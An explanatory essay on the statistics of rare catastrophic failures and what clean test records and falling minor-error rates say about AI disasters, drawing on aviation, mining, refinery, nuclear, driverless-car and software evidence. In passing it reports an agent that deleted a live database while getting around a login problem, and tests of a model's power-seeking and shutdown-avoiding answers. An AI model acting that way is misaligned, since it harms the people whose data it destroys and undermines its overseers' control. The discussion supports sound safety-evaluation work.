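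Some errors can occur only at large scale. An agent that manages one electrical substation never handles a failure spreading through a national grid, so a flawless record at the substation doesn't show how it would respond to one. Engineers can simulate such a failure and ask people who have managed real ones. If the simulation is wrong and nobody has that experience, the agent's response will first be properly tested during a real failure.

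## Estimating the worst failures from ordinary tests

A flawless test record can't show how an AI system would handle its first real emergency, but it is evidence that terrible failures are fairly rare. Developers try a system on thousands or millions of inputs before they release it, and the more inputs it handles without a terrible failure, the rarer such failures are likely to be.

### What a clean record rules out

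Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* on every use, independently of other uses. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can therefore rule out failure rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. After 300 operations without a death, for example, a surgeon still can't rule out a death rate of one in 100.

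If an AI system passes a million tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, ten billion uses would produce 30,000 failures. To be 95% confident that the expected number was below one, the developer would need 30 billion tests without a failure, or three for every use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that expected failures rise in direct proportion to use. Testing that was adequate for a small release can therefore be inadequate for a large one.

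The figure of 30,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can lead to bad decisions. Suppose 50 patients have had a new operation and none has died, while the old operation kills 4%. The upper limit for the new operation is about 6%, so a surgeon comparing the two figures would keep the old one. But if the new operation also killed 4%, there would be only a 13% chance of seeing no deaths in 50 patients, so the evidence favours the new one. The paper recommends using everything known about the risk instead of the most pessimistic figure the data allow.

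The rule of three also assumes independent trials, which AI tests often aren't. If a developer runs 10 tasks 100 times each and failure depends mainly on the task, the result is closer to 10 trials than to 1,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26% instead of 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero and near-zero results that AI developers had published. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task's complexity. The rule doesn't apply directly to these counts. A published rate of 0% without the number of trials is even less useful, since it may be a small rate rounded down.

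Human review can also hide how often an agent fails. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent act alone once a reviewer has approved ten of its actions in a row. Ten clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. Worse, the count returns to zero whenever the reviewer rejects an action, so it includes only actions that a human approved. If the reviewer was catching the bad ones, the clean run reflects the reviewer's performance rather than how often the agent fails without review, which is what the operator needs to know.

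### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem long before modern AI. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

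*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to confirm a similar standard by testing. Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures.

| Copies running at once | Expected wait for the first failure |
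|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would give only a rough estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take longer still.

Programmers normally fix the bugs they find, which makes each version more reliable than the last, but this doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after one fix to less than 0.1% after six. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

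Testing reveals the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so the bugs that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times as long. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A bug that rare may still be minor, such as one that misprints a date, because testing selects bugs by how often they cause failures rather than by how much harm they do.

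Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, a 10% chance of another 9,000 and a 0.1% chance of another 999,000. The observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving the system even odds of lasting another billion.

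Someone with good reasons to trust the design can be more confident than this, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without a failure, after testing for only 1,000 hours, must have roughly that much confidence before the test begins. A development method's past successes provide some support, but less than one might hope. If the method has produced ten adequate systems out of ten, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that the next system will be adequate is 11/12, or about 92%.

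Engineers may greatly overestimate the reliability of a redundant system if they test its parts separately and assume the parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same job, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. But if the same inputs cause all three to fail, joint failures might occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would then have a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system was over 300 times as reliable as it was. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than they would be if the versions failed independently.

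Checks on AI systems can also miss the same errors. In Anthropic's coding study, the human testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. At their overall refusal rate, they would have stopped about 16. Multiplying the two checks' separate failure rates would therefore have underestimated how often both fail.

Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. The testing required depends on how many inputs a system must handle, and a flight control program handles ten or more a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing to meet the standard, and a system with one input a month would need 16 days. An AI system that advises on a few large decisions a year might qualify. However, the tests would have to resemble the real decisions,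 and someone would have to judge whether the answers were right, which often takes longer than producing them.

Computers have become much faster since 1993. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now simulate enormous numbers of tests. They say the main doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program marking the answers is correct. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

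The aviation figure also doesn't transfer directly to AI. Navaie uses it only as an analogy, because AI lacks the long accident records, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that would make a specific target meaningful. But the arithmetic does apply to any system whose only evidence of safety is that it hasn't failed yet.

### When a few events carry most of the harm

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often failures happen, but it doesn't account for how much harm each one does. If each failure cost a trillion dollars, a failure rate of three in a million would still mean an expected loss of $3 million per use.

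A common model for heavy-tailed harm is the *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that an event is more than *x* times the minimum size is 1/*x*^*α*. A smaller exponent *α* gives a heavier tail. For any *α* above 1, the largest events, making up a fraction *q* of all events, account for *q*^(1 − 1/*α*) of the total harm. When *α* is 1.16, the largest 20% of events account for 80% of the total, which is the 80/20 rule, and the largest 1% account for about 53%. By contrast, the tallest 1% of adults account for only slightly more than 1% of everyone's combined height.

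Suppose a company's AI errors follow this distribution and the smallest costs $1,000. The average error costs $7,250, and each of the worst 1% costs more than about $53,000. A sample with none of the worst 1% will average about $3,440 per error, less than half the true average. A random sample of 100 errors has a 37% chance of missing the worst 1% entirely.

Bigger samples help only slowly. Each sample in the table has about a 90% chance of missing every error in the group listed beside it.

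| Errors in the sample | Errors it will probably miss | Their share of all harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The worst 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | The worst 1 in 100,000 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | The worst 1 in 10 million | 11% |

So even after a million errors, a company would probably have seen none from a group that accounts for a ninth of the harm. It would have no obvious sign that anything was missing, since its running average might have looked steady for years.

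Nobody has shown that harm from AI errors has an exponent of 1.16, and the result depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 3, the worst 1% of events would account for only about 5% of the total harm. With an exponent of 1 or less, the theoretical average would be infinite, and the sample average would never converge, however much data was collected. A spending limit or physical constraint can also cap the harm from a single event. A company could try to estimate the exponent from its own records, but they contain few of the extreme events needed to do so.

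### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

All of these calculations treat a test as either a pass or a failure. A model that came within a hair of giving a dangerous answer gets the same mark as one that was never close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the information that this throws away. Their method has four steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the *elicitation probability*. A tester can sample many answers and count, or calculate the probability of one particular answer directly from the model.
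2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. The share of queries that score above a given level is the *survival function*.
4. Plot the logarithm of the survival function against the score, fit a straight line to those ten points and extend it. For a release that will receive 100,000 queries, read off the score that one query in 100,000 should reach.

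The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The line is approximately straight for one of these, the Gumbel pattern.

Suppose that the tenth-highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. A query ten times as rare has reduced the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, which is a third. If the line is straight, each further tenfold step reduces it by another third. (For simplicity, this example draws the line through two points instead of fitting it to ten.)

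| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries once, the model would almost certainly have passed every time. But the forecast is that a million queries will include one that produces the behaviour in about 1 of every 15 attempts.

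Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They then made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared each forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

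The straight-line method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a single bell curve to all the scores. Its forecasts were also too low less often, 34% of the time compared with 72%, which matters because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

The researchers also tried a task closer to misalignment. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions where some answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points when no test had yet pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be poor predictors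 of what it would do as an agent.

None of these experiments involved honest mistakes, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the model's intentions. A developer could use the same method to estimate the probability that an agent deletes the wrong folder in each of 1,000 test projects. A more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts at most a thousandfold, while going from a million tests to ten billion uses would be a ten-thousandfold extension. They expect the line to continue that far, but checking would have required millions or billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask as they learn what a system can do.

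### Where the line breaks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what such a forecast requires. The tail must stay straight on the logarithmic plot out to the rarity being forecast, and the tests must include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures.

If the tail curves, the forecast will be too high when the scores level off and too low when they climb faster than the line.

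A test set that is missing a kind of input is more dangerous, because it makes the forecast too low. One of the paper's experiments uses a *gridworld*, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares to reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. A test set of 96 layouts has roughly an 87% chance of containing none with traps, while a later set of 1,920 contains about three on average. If the test set has no layouts with traps, a line fitted to its scores describes only how the agent performs on safe layouts.

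If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals nothing about its behaviour on a rare kind, no forecast based on the common inputs can be reliable, however sophisticated the curve-fitting. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a similar mathematical result, that a finite set of observations can't in general certify how a system will behave over an unlimited range of inputs. Because this result concerns the worst case, useful guarantees may still be possible for a narrow system with a known range of inputs.

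The problem also occurs outside artificial examples. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven.

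All the models were tested on prompts from the same collection, so this is weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be. But random noise usually makes the method's forecasts too high, so consistently low forecasts are harder to dismiss as noise. The forecasts also failed without extrapolating far. In one example, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a probability about 60 times too low for the worst of 2,050, although Schwarzer and Niekum chose that example to illustrate a large error.

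### Making failures easier to forecast or to find

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple forecast works. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small group representing the tests and a large group representing real use. They make a forecast from the small group, compare it with the worst scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

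A model could become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. On a task where a model must keep a password secret, training without a safeguard against this improved the forecast, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising an input's risk score.

With that safeguard, the special training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password task and 14 in the gridworld, so the errors themselves shrank by factors of about 8 and 4. In the password task, simply training the model to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. But in the gridworld, simply training the agent to do its job better cut it by a factor of 15, so the special training had an advantage there only after the researchers applied a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts.

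Results on the toxic prompts were more modest. Earlier attempts at the training had wrecked the models' ability to reply, but a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts that the models hadn't trained on. The largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading systems are likely to have.

Training against a risk score can also make the score unreliable. The password score covered only the first piece of text in a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none after.

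Another approach, *importance sampling*, is to produce the rare failures on purpose and then adjust the measured failure rate to account for this. Suppose one input in a million is dangerous, and a tester makes such inputs 10,000 times as common, so they make up 1% of the tests. Out of 10,000 tests, 100 use dangerous inputs, and 20 of those fail. Dividing the observed failure rate of 20 in 10,000 by 10,000 gives the real rate, one in five million. Ordinary testing would need about five million tests to find one failure.

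In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation as ways to estimate how often a language model produces a particular rare output. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent method, whose estimates were within a factor of three of the reference failure rate for 30 of its 35 main targets. The targets include coding habits, such as comparing two security tokens directly instead of through a function.

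Importance sampling avoids the long extrapolation, but the tester has to know which inputs to make more common. Jones and colleagues see the same problem in any deliberate search for failures, which can miss them if testers look in the wrong place. Schwarzer and Niekum add that causing many severe failures on purpose may itself be dangerous. This isn't a problem when the failure is a badly written line of code, but provoking an agent's worst errors on a working power grid could cause serious harm.

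### From behaviour to harm

These methods address part of the selection argument. Testers can learn something about extreme failures from ordinary tests if they record how close each test came to failing and if the worst inputs resemble the tested ones. Developers can also run the tests before release, when nobody has yet corrected anything, so the results avoid the filter that distorts incident records. Developers can learn more about the tail from these results than from any average correction rate.

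An elicitation probability measures how likely a model is to do something, but the risk also depends on whether people can correct the action and how much harm it does if they can't. An agent might be equally likely to delete the wrong folder and to pay the wrong person, so the two forecasts would be identical. But if backups could undo most of the deletions and few recipients returned the money, far more of the payments would do lasting harm.

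A tester also has to name a behaviour before scoring how close a model came to it, but some unintended errors are ones nobody has thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this by setting an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not seen in any earlier session. An older method, the Good–Turing estimate, illustrates the basic idea. If 1,000 test sessions include 12 kinds of failure that each appeared exactly once, the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind is about 12 in 1,000. The newer limit remains valid even if testers check it continually and stop whenever they like, so it can help them decide when to stop. But it doesn't distinguish a new way of garbling a reply from a new way of wiping a database.

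In principle, researchers could apply the straight-line method to correction. They could record how much of the correction window was left when someone caught each error, give the highest scores to the errors caught with the least time left, and forecast how often nobody will catch an error in time. This would require detection times for large numbers of errors, including harmless ones, which few organisations record. The problem that Schwarzer and Niekum found would also apply. An irreversible payment is a different kind of error from a deletion caught with an hour to spare, so a line fitted to such deletions may be useless for forecasting such payments.

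## Whether fewer small failures mean fewer disasters

Mines, refineries and nuclear plants have recorded both small failures and disasters for decades, so researchers can check whether the two rise and fall together. If they do, a falling rate of small AI errors would be a reason to expect fewer catastrophic ones. The two move together in some records but not in others, mostly depending on whether the small failures have the same causes as the large ones.

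### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich used insurance data to argue that for every accident that caused a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many concluded that cutting minor injuries would reduce major ones in proportion. Heinrich didn't claim this, according to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things…* (2024), a study of construction accidents.

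Critics attacked both the data and the conclusion. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports one consultant's complaint that Heinrich relied on accident reports written by supervisors. It also quotes Taubitz, a former global safety director of General Motors, who noticed in the late 1980s that the hazards killing workers had nothing to do with the ones causing sprains and strains. He said senior managers' faith in the triangle made them hard to convince.

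National figures are also evidence against a fixed ratio. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities* reports that over 15 years the US rate of recorded nonfatal injuries fell by 51%, while the rate of deaths fell by only 25.5%. Part of the gap may come from reporting, since an employer can leave a sprain out of its records much more easily than a death.

The same study examined 1,028 injuries and near misses from seven multinational companies. Reviewers judged whether each event could realistically kill someone or cause a life-changing injury if it happened again. A fall from a height could, unlike most back strains from lifting a box. About 21% of the events had this potential, and among nonserious injuries the share ranged from 10% to 36% across companies. A company could therefore eliminate most of its injuries without removing any of the dangerous ones.

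The researchers then compared the causes of 55 events that had serious potential with those of 35 that didn't.

| Main cause | Serious potential | No serious potential |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of life-saving rules or programs | 42% | 0% |
| Unnoticed change during a routine task | 29% | 17% |
| Other human factors | 11% | 74% |

The contrast in the top row partly reflects which work the rules cover. Companies write life-saving rules for dangerous work, such as entering a confined space, so those rules were unlikely to have failed when someone tripped in a car park. The study also excluded explosions and other accidents with multiple deaths, which are the closest equivalent to an AI catastrophe.

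The construction study tried to reduce this sort of bias by not telling its panel of safety experts how badly anyone had been hurt. The experts read accounts of 38 incidents and judged whether each of seven possible causes was present. A *direct control*, a safeguard that works even if the worker makes a mistake, was missing in all 13 cases of serious injury or death but in only one of the 13 minor injuries. Workers lacked an adequate plan, or hadn't followed the one they had, in 92% of the serious cases and 23% of the minor ones.

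Hiding the outcomes didn't fully solve the problem. The study counted an injury as minor only if it involved less than 500 joules of energy, roughly that of a 50-kilogram weight falling one metre. A slip on a flat floor may not require a direct control, so the lack of one would rarely count as a cause.

Workers had grown too comfortable with the hazard in 77% of the serious accidents and 85% of the minor ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The serious accidents also had much the same causes as 12 near misses in which a worker faced a dangerous amount of energy without a direct control. So carelessness may contribute equally to minor and serious accidents, while severity depends on the hazard and whether anything protects the worker from it.

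The best evidence for the triangle comes from *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020). It used records from 27,466 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the probability of a fatal accident.

| Additional incident | Without adjustment | Adjusted for hours worked |
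|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury causing lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the effect disappears after the adjustment because a mine with more workers has more accidents of every kind. Moore and colleagues warn that adjusting for hours could also hide some of the real effect, so they treat the two columns as upper and lower bounds.

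Near misses still predicted deaths after the adjustment, but most ordinary injuries didn't. The types of incident may explain the difference. Roof falls, which can easily kill someone, made up 73% of the near misses, while more than half of the ordinary reportable injuries came from handling materials or using hand tools. Moore and colleagues likewise suggest that ordinary injuries may have less in common with fatal accidents.

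### The refinery with improving injury figures

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded. The blast killed 15 people and injured 180.

BP had been getting better at *personal safety*, or preventing injuries such as falls and cuts. Refineries also need *process safety*, which means keeping dangerous materials under control, for example by maintaining pipes, testing alarms and making sure operators know how full a tower is. Wearing gloves and holding the handrail help protect a worker from injury, but they don't make the worker less likely to overfill a tower.

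BP paid for an independent inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker. Its central finding, quoted in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, was that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, blamed failures at every level of the company and told BP to adopt new ways of measuring safety.

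Managers who rely on good injury figures may spend less on checking for hazards that the figures don't cover, though the panel didn't find that good figures cause explosions. An AI developer could overlook hazards in the same way if it measured safety by how often users correct bad answers, then gave the system control of equipment that those users never see.

*New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (Krause, 2010) lists other disasters that followed years of low or improving injury rates, including the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because recorded injury rates were falling across the United States, and almost any company that had a disaster would have had improving figures beforehand. To find out whether those figures predict disasters, researchers would also need to look at companies that had none. The cases do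 show that a company with a good injury record can still be extremely dangerous.

### Fewer nuclear accidents, but a heavier tail

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, studied accidents across the nuclear industry over time. They collected 174, counting any unintended event at a nuclear facility that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. The cost of each accident included losses such as property, evacuation and clean-up, plus $6 million for each death, all in 2013 dollars. Their main analysis covered accidents costing at least $20 million, because records of smaller ones are less complete.

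These accidents became less frequent from the 1970s until around the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. The rate then levelled off at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one a year worldwide. The median cost also fell, from $283 million for the 44 accidents before 1980 to $77 million for the 59 after.

After 1980, however, the cost distribution had a much heavier tail than before, closely following a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.55. With that exponent, about one accident in 30 costs more than $10 billion, even though the median is close to $70 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster alone accounted for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. Tracking only the number of accidents or their median cost would have shown clear progress but missed most of the losses.

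The theoretical average cost is infinite when the exponent is below 1, so Wheatley and colleagues set a maximum cost per accident. If no accident could cost more than Fukushima, the expected loss would be about $1.5 billion a year. If the maximum were ten times higher, the expected loss would be about $5.5 billion a year, and most of it would come from accidents larger than any that have happened.

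The reason the pattern changed is less clear. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry both improved safety and reported more small accidents. Better reporting would lower the median even if nothing became safer. They also raise the possibility that measures which suppress small accidents make extreme ones more likely, but they can't test this with their data. Costs before and after 1980 differed by more than chance would explain, but their test compared the whole distributions, so the fall in ordinary costs could account for much of the result. The evidence for a heavier tail depends on a few very large accidents, including one at a Soviet reactor and one caused by a tsunami.

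The radiation figures suggest that the largest accidents may be a separate kind. Wheatley and colleagues measured releases on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step means ten times as much radiation. Most releases followed a steady pattern up to about level 5, but four accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, formed a cluster between levels 7 and 8. Wheatley and colleagues call such events *dragon kings*, extremes that don't belong to the same distribution as smaller events. One possible reason is that once enough systems have failed, each failure causes others and operators lose control.

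A likelihood test on only 15 accidents favoured treating the largest as a separate group, with a p-value of 0.04. The evidence for financial losses was weaker. A follow-up, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), used other tests and also concluded that the largest nuclear accidents were dragon kings. If so, we can learn little from the small accidents about how bad the worst can get, because whatever makes the worst ones grow doesn't operate in the small ones.

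### Crashes that driverless cars avoid

The optimists' strongest evidence involves AI directly. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The table shows the approximate numbers these percentages imply.

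| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, and their crashes are also less likely to be serious. If their injury crashes had been serious as often as human drivers' are, about 10 would have been serious instead of three. The chance of getting three or fewer by luck would be less than 1%.

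The types of crash help explain this. The cars avoided 96% of the expected injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% of the expected front-to-rear ones. Front-to-rear collisions therefore made up about 48% of their injury crashes, compared with an expected 17% or so. It seems likely that being hit from behind tends to do less harm than being hit from the side. If so, this selection effect favours the optimists.

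The comparison isn't perfect. The US road safety regulator estimates that drivers never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo increased the human figure to allow for them. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo made no such adjustment for serious injuries. Because there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction in those could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the government, and anyone can download the data.

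Minor and serious car crashes often have the same causes. A car that fails to notice a cyclist may miss them by a few centimetres, knock them over or kill them, depending on speed and luck. Better detection prevents all three. Waymo's engineers can therefore learn about deadly crashes from near misses, which are much more common.

The figures can't show what happens with the most extreme failures. Waymo says its cars haven't driven far enough to show a statistically significant change in fatal crashes alone. The figures also exclude freeways, and they cover crashes that mostly happen one at a time, whereas a faulty software update could affect the whole fleet at once. Millions of miles driven with the old software would provide little evidence about that risk.

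### Simple bugs behind large software failures

Software engineers have also found simple causes behind some of their worst failures. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Ding Yuan and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 failures in five systems that store or process data across many computers. It classified 48 of them as catastrophic because they stopped all or most users from using the system normally.

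In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error it should have recovered from, then handled it incorrectly. Suppose one computer briefly loses its connection. The program detects the loss, but the programmer never finished the code for handling it, so the whole system shuts down. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of this error-handling code could have revealed the mistakes behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

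Developers can cause harmless errors on purpose and see how the software responds, without having to predict the exact sequence of events that would lead to a disaster. They could test an AI agent in a similar way by giving it a wrong password or an unexpectedly empty folder and checking whether it stops. PocketOS's agent deleted a live database while trying to get around a login problem, so a test like this might have exposed that behaviour beforehand.

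But ordinary use wouldn't necessarily reveal these mistakes, because error-handling code runs only when something goes wrong. It can stay broken for years while everything else works well. The study supports deliberate testing much more than trust in a record of few failures. The failures were also catastrophic only for the software's users, and most such systems can restart after an outage.

### Turning near misses into accident estimates

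Nuclear meltdowns are too rare for regulators to calculate their frequency by counting them. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has instead run the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates how close each reported problem came to damaging a reactor's core.

Analysts start with a model of the combinations of failures that could damage the core. They mark the equipment that failed during the event, then calculate the probability that the other failures needed to damage the core would also have happened. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The other generator works, but it had a 1 in 50 chance of failing. If it had, there was a 1 in 10 chance that workers wouldn't have restored power in time. The event therefore had a 1 in 500 chance of damaging the core.

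The program counts an event as a precursor if its probability of leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Analysts can also add up these probabilities to estimate the expected number of damaged cores, even if no core has ever been damaged. If a country's reactors had 20 precursors in a year, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of damaging a core, the expected number for that year would be 0.001.

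Precursors can closely resemble disasters. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. They found the problem after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9% power and suffered no damage. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, but their reactor was running at nearly full power and part of its core melted. The earlier event had revealed the danger, but the warning hadn't reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

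The method's accuracy depends on the model. Analysts can't assign a probability to a path nobody has thought of, and a model of equipment failures inside a plant may leave out a flood that disables all the equipment at once. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, which analysed a large collection of precursors, attributes 95% of the risk to external factors. It also found that the largest events formed a separate runaway group, as Wheatley and colleagues had found.

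Counting minor events works less well than analysing them. *Correlation between events with different safety significance in nuclear power plants* (2022) used six databases to test whether minor and major events rise and fall together. They did, but less strongly and consistently than one might expect. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, has noted that as safety improves, serious incidents become too rare to support meaningful statistical conclusions.

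### When small and large failures share causes

The car crashes and reactor near misses were informative because only a few details separated them from disasters. At Davis-Besse, the main difference was the reactor's power level. A cut finger at Texas City, by contrast, could not have led to an explosion even with worse luck.

If engineers reduce the causes of small failures by some percentage, disasters will fall by that percentage multiplied by the share of disasters that have the same causes. For example, if engineers eliminate 80% of small failures and half of disasters share their causes, disasters will fall by 40%. If only a tenth of disasters do, they will fall by 8%.

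The US workplace figures would fit this model if half of all deaths shared causes with ordinary injuries, since the death rate fell by half as much as the injury rate. Other explanations fit too, including incomplete reporting of injuries. The model assumes engineers reduce all shared causes equally, but in practice they may start with whichever cause produces the most complaints.

The construction study describes research by Bellamy (2015), who compared fatal and nonfatal accidents in the Netherlands that involved the same type of hazard. Every cause of a fatal accident also appeared in nonfatal ones, but in different proportions. For example, a ventilation failure was present in 36% of fatal explosions and 13% of nonfatal ones. Investigators who studied only the nonfatal accidents would have found that ventilation mattered but underestimated how much.

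This suggests sorting AI errors by what would have had to be different for each one to cause a disaster. If an agent deletes a test database because it mistook one system for another, it might delete a hospital's live records for the same reason. The only differences would be which systems it can access and whether there is a backup. Reducing that kind of confusion should reduce both small and large losses. But completely stopping chatbots from inventing book titles might not make an agent with access to a power grid any safer.

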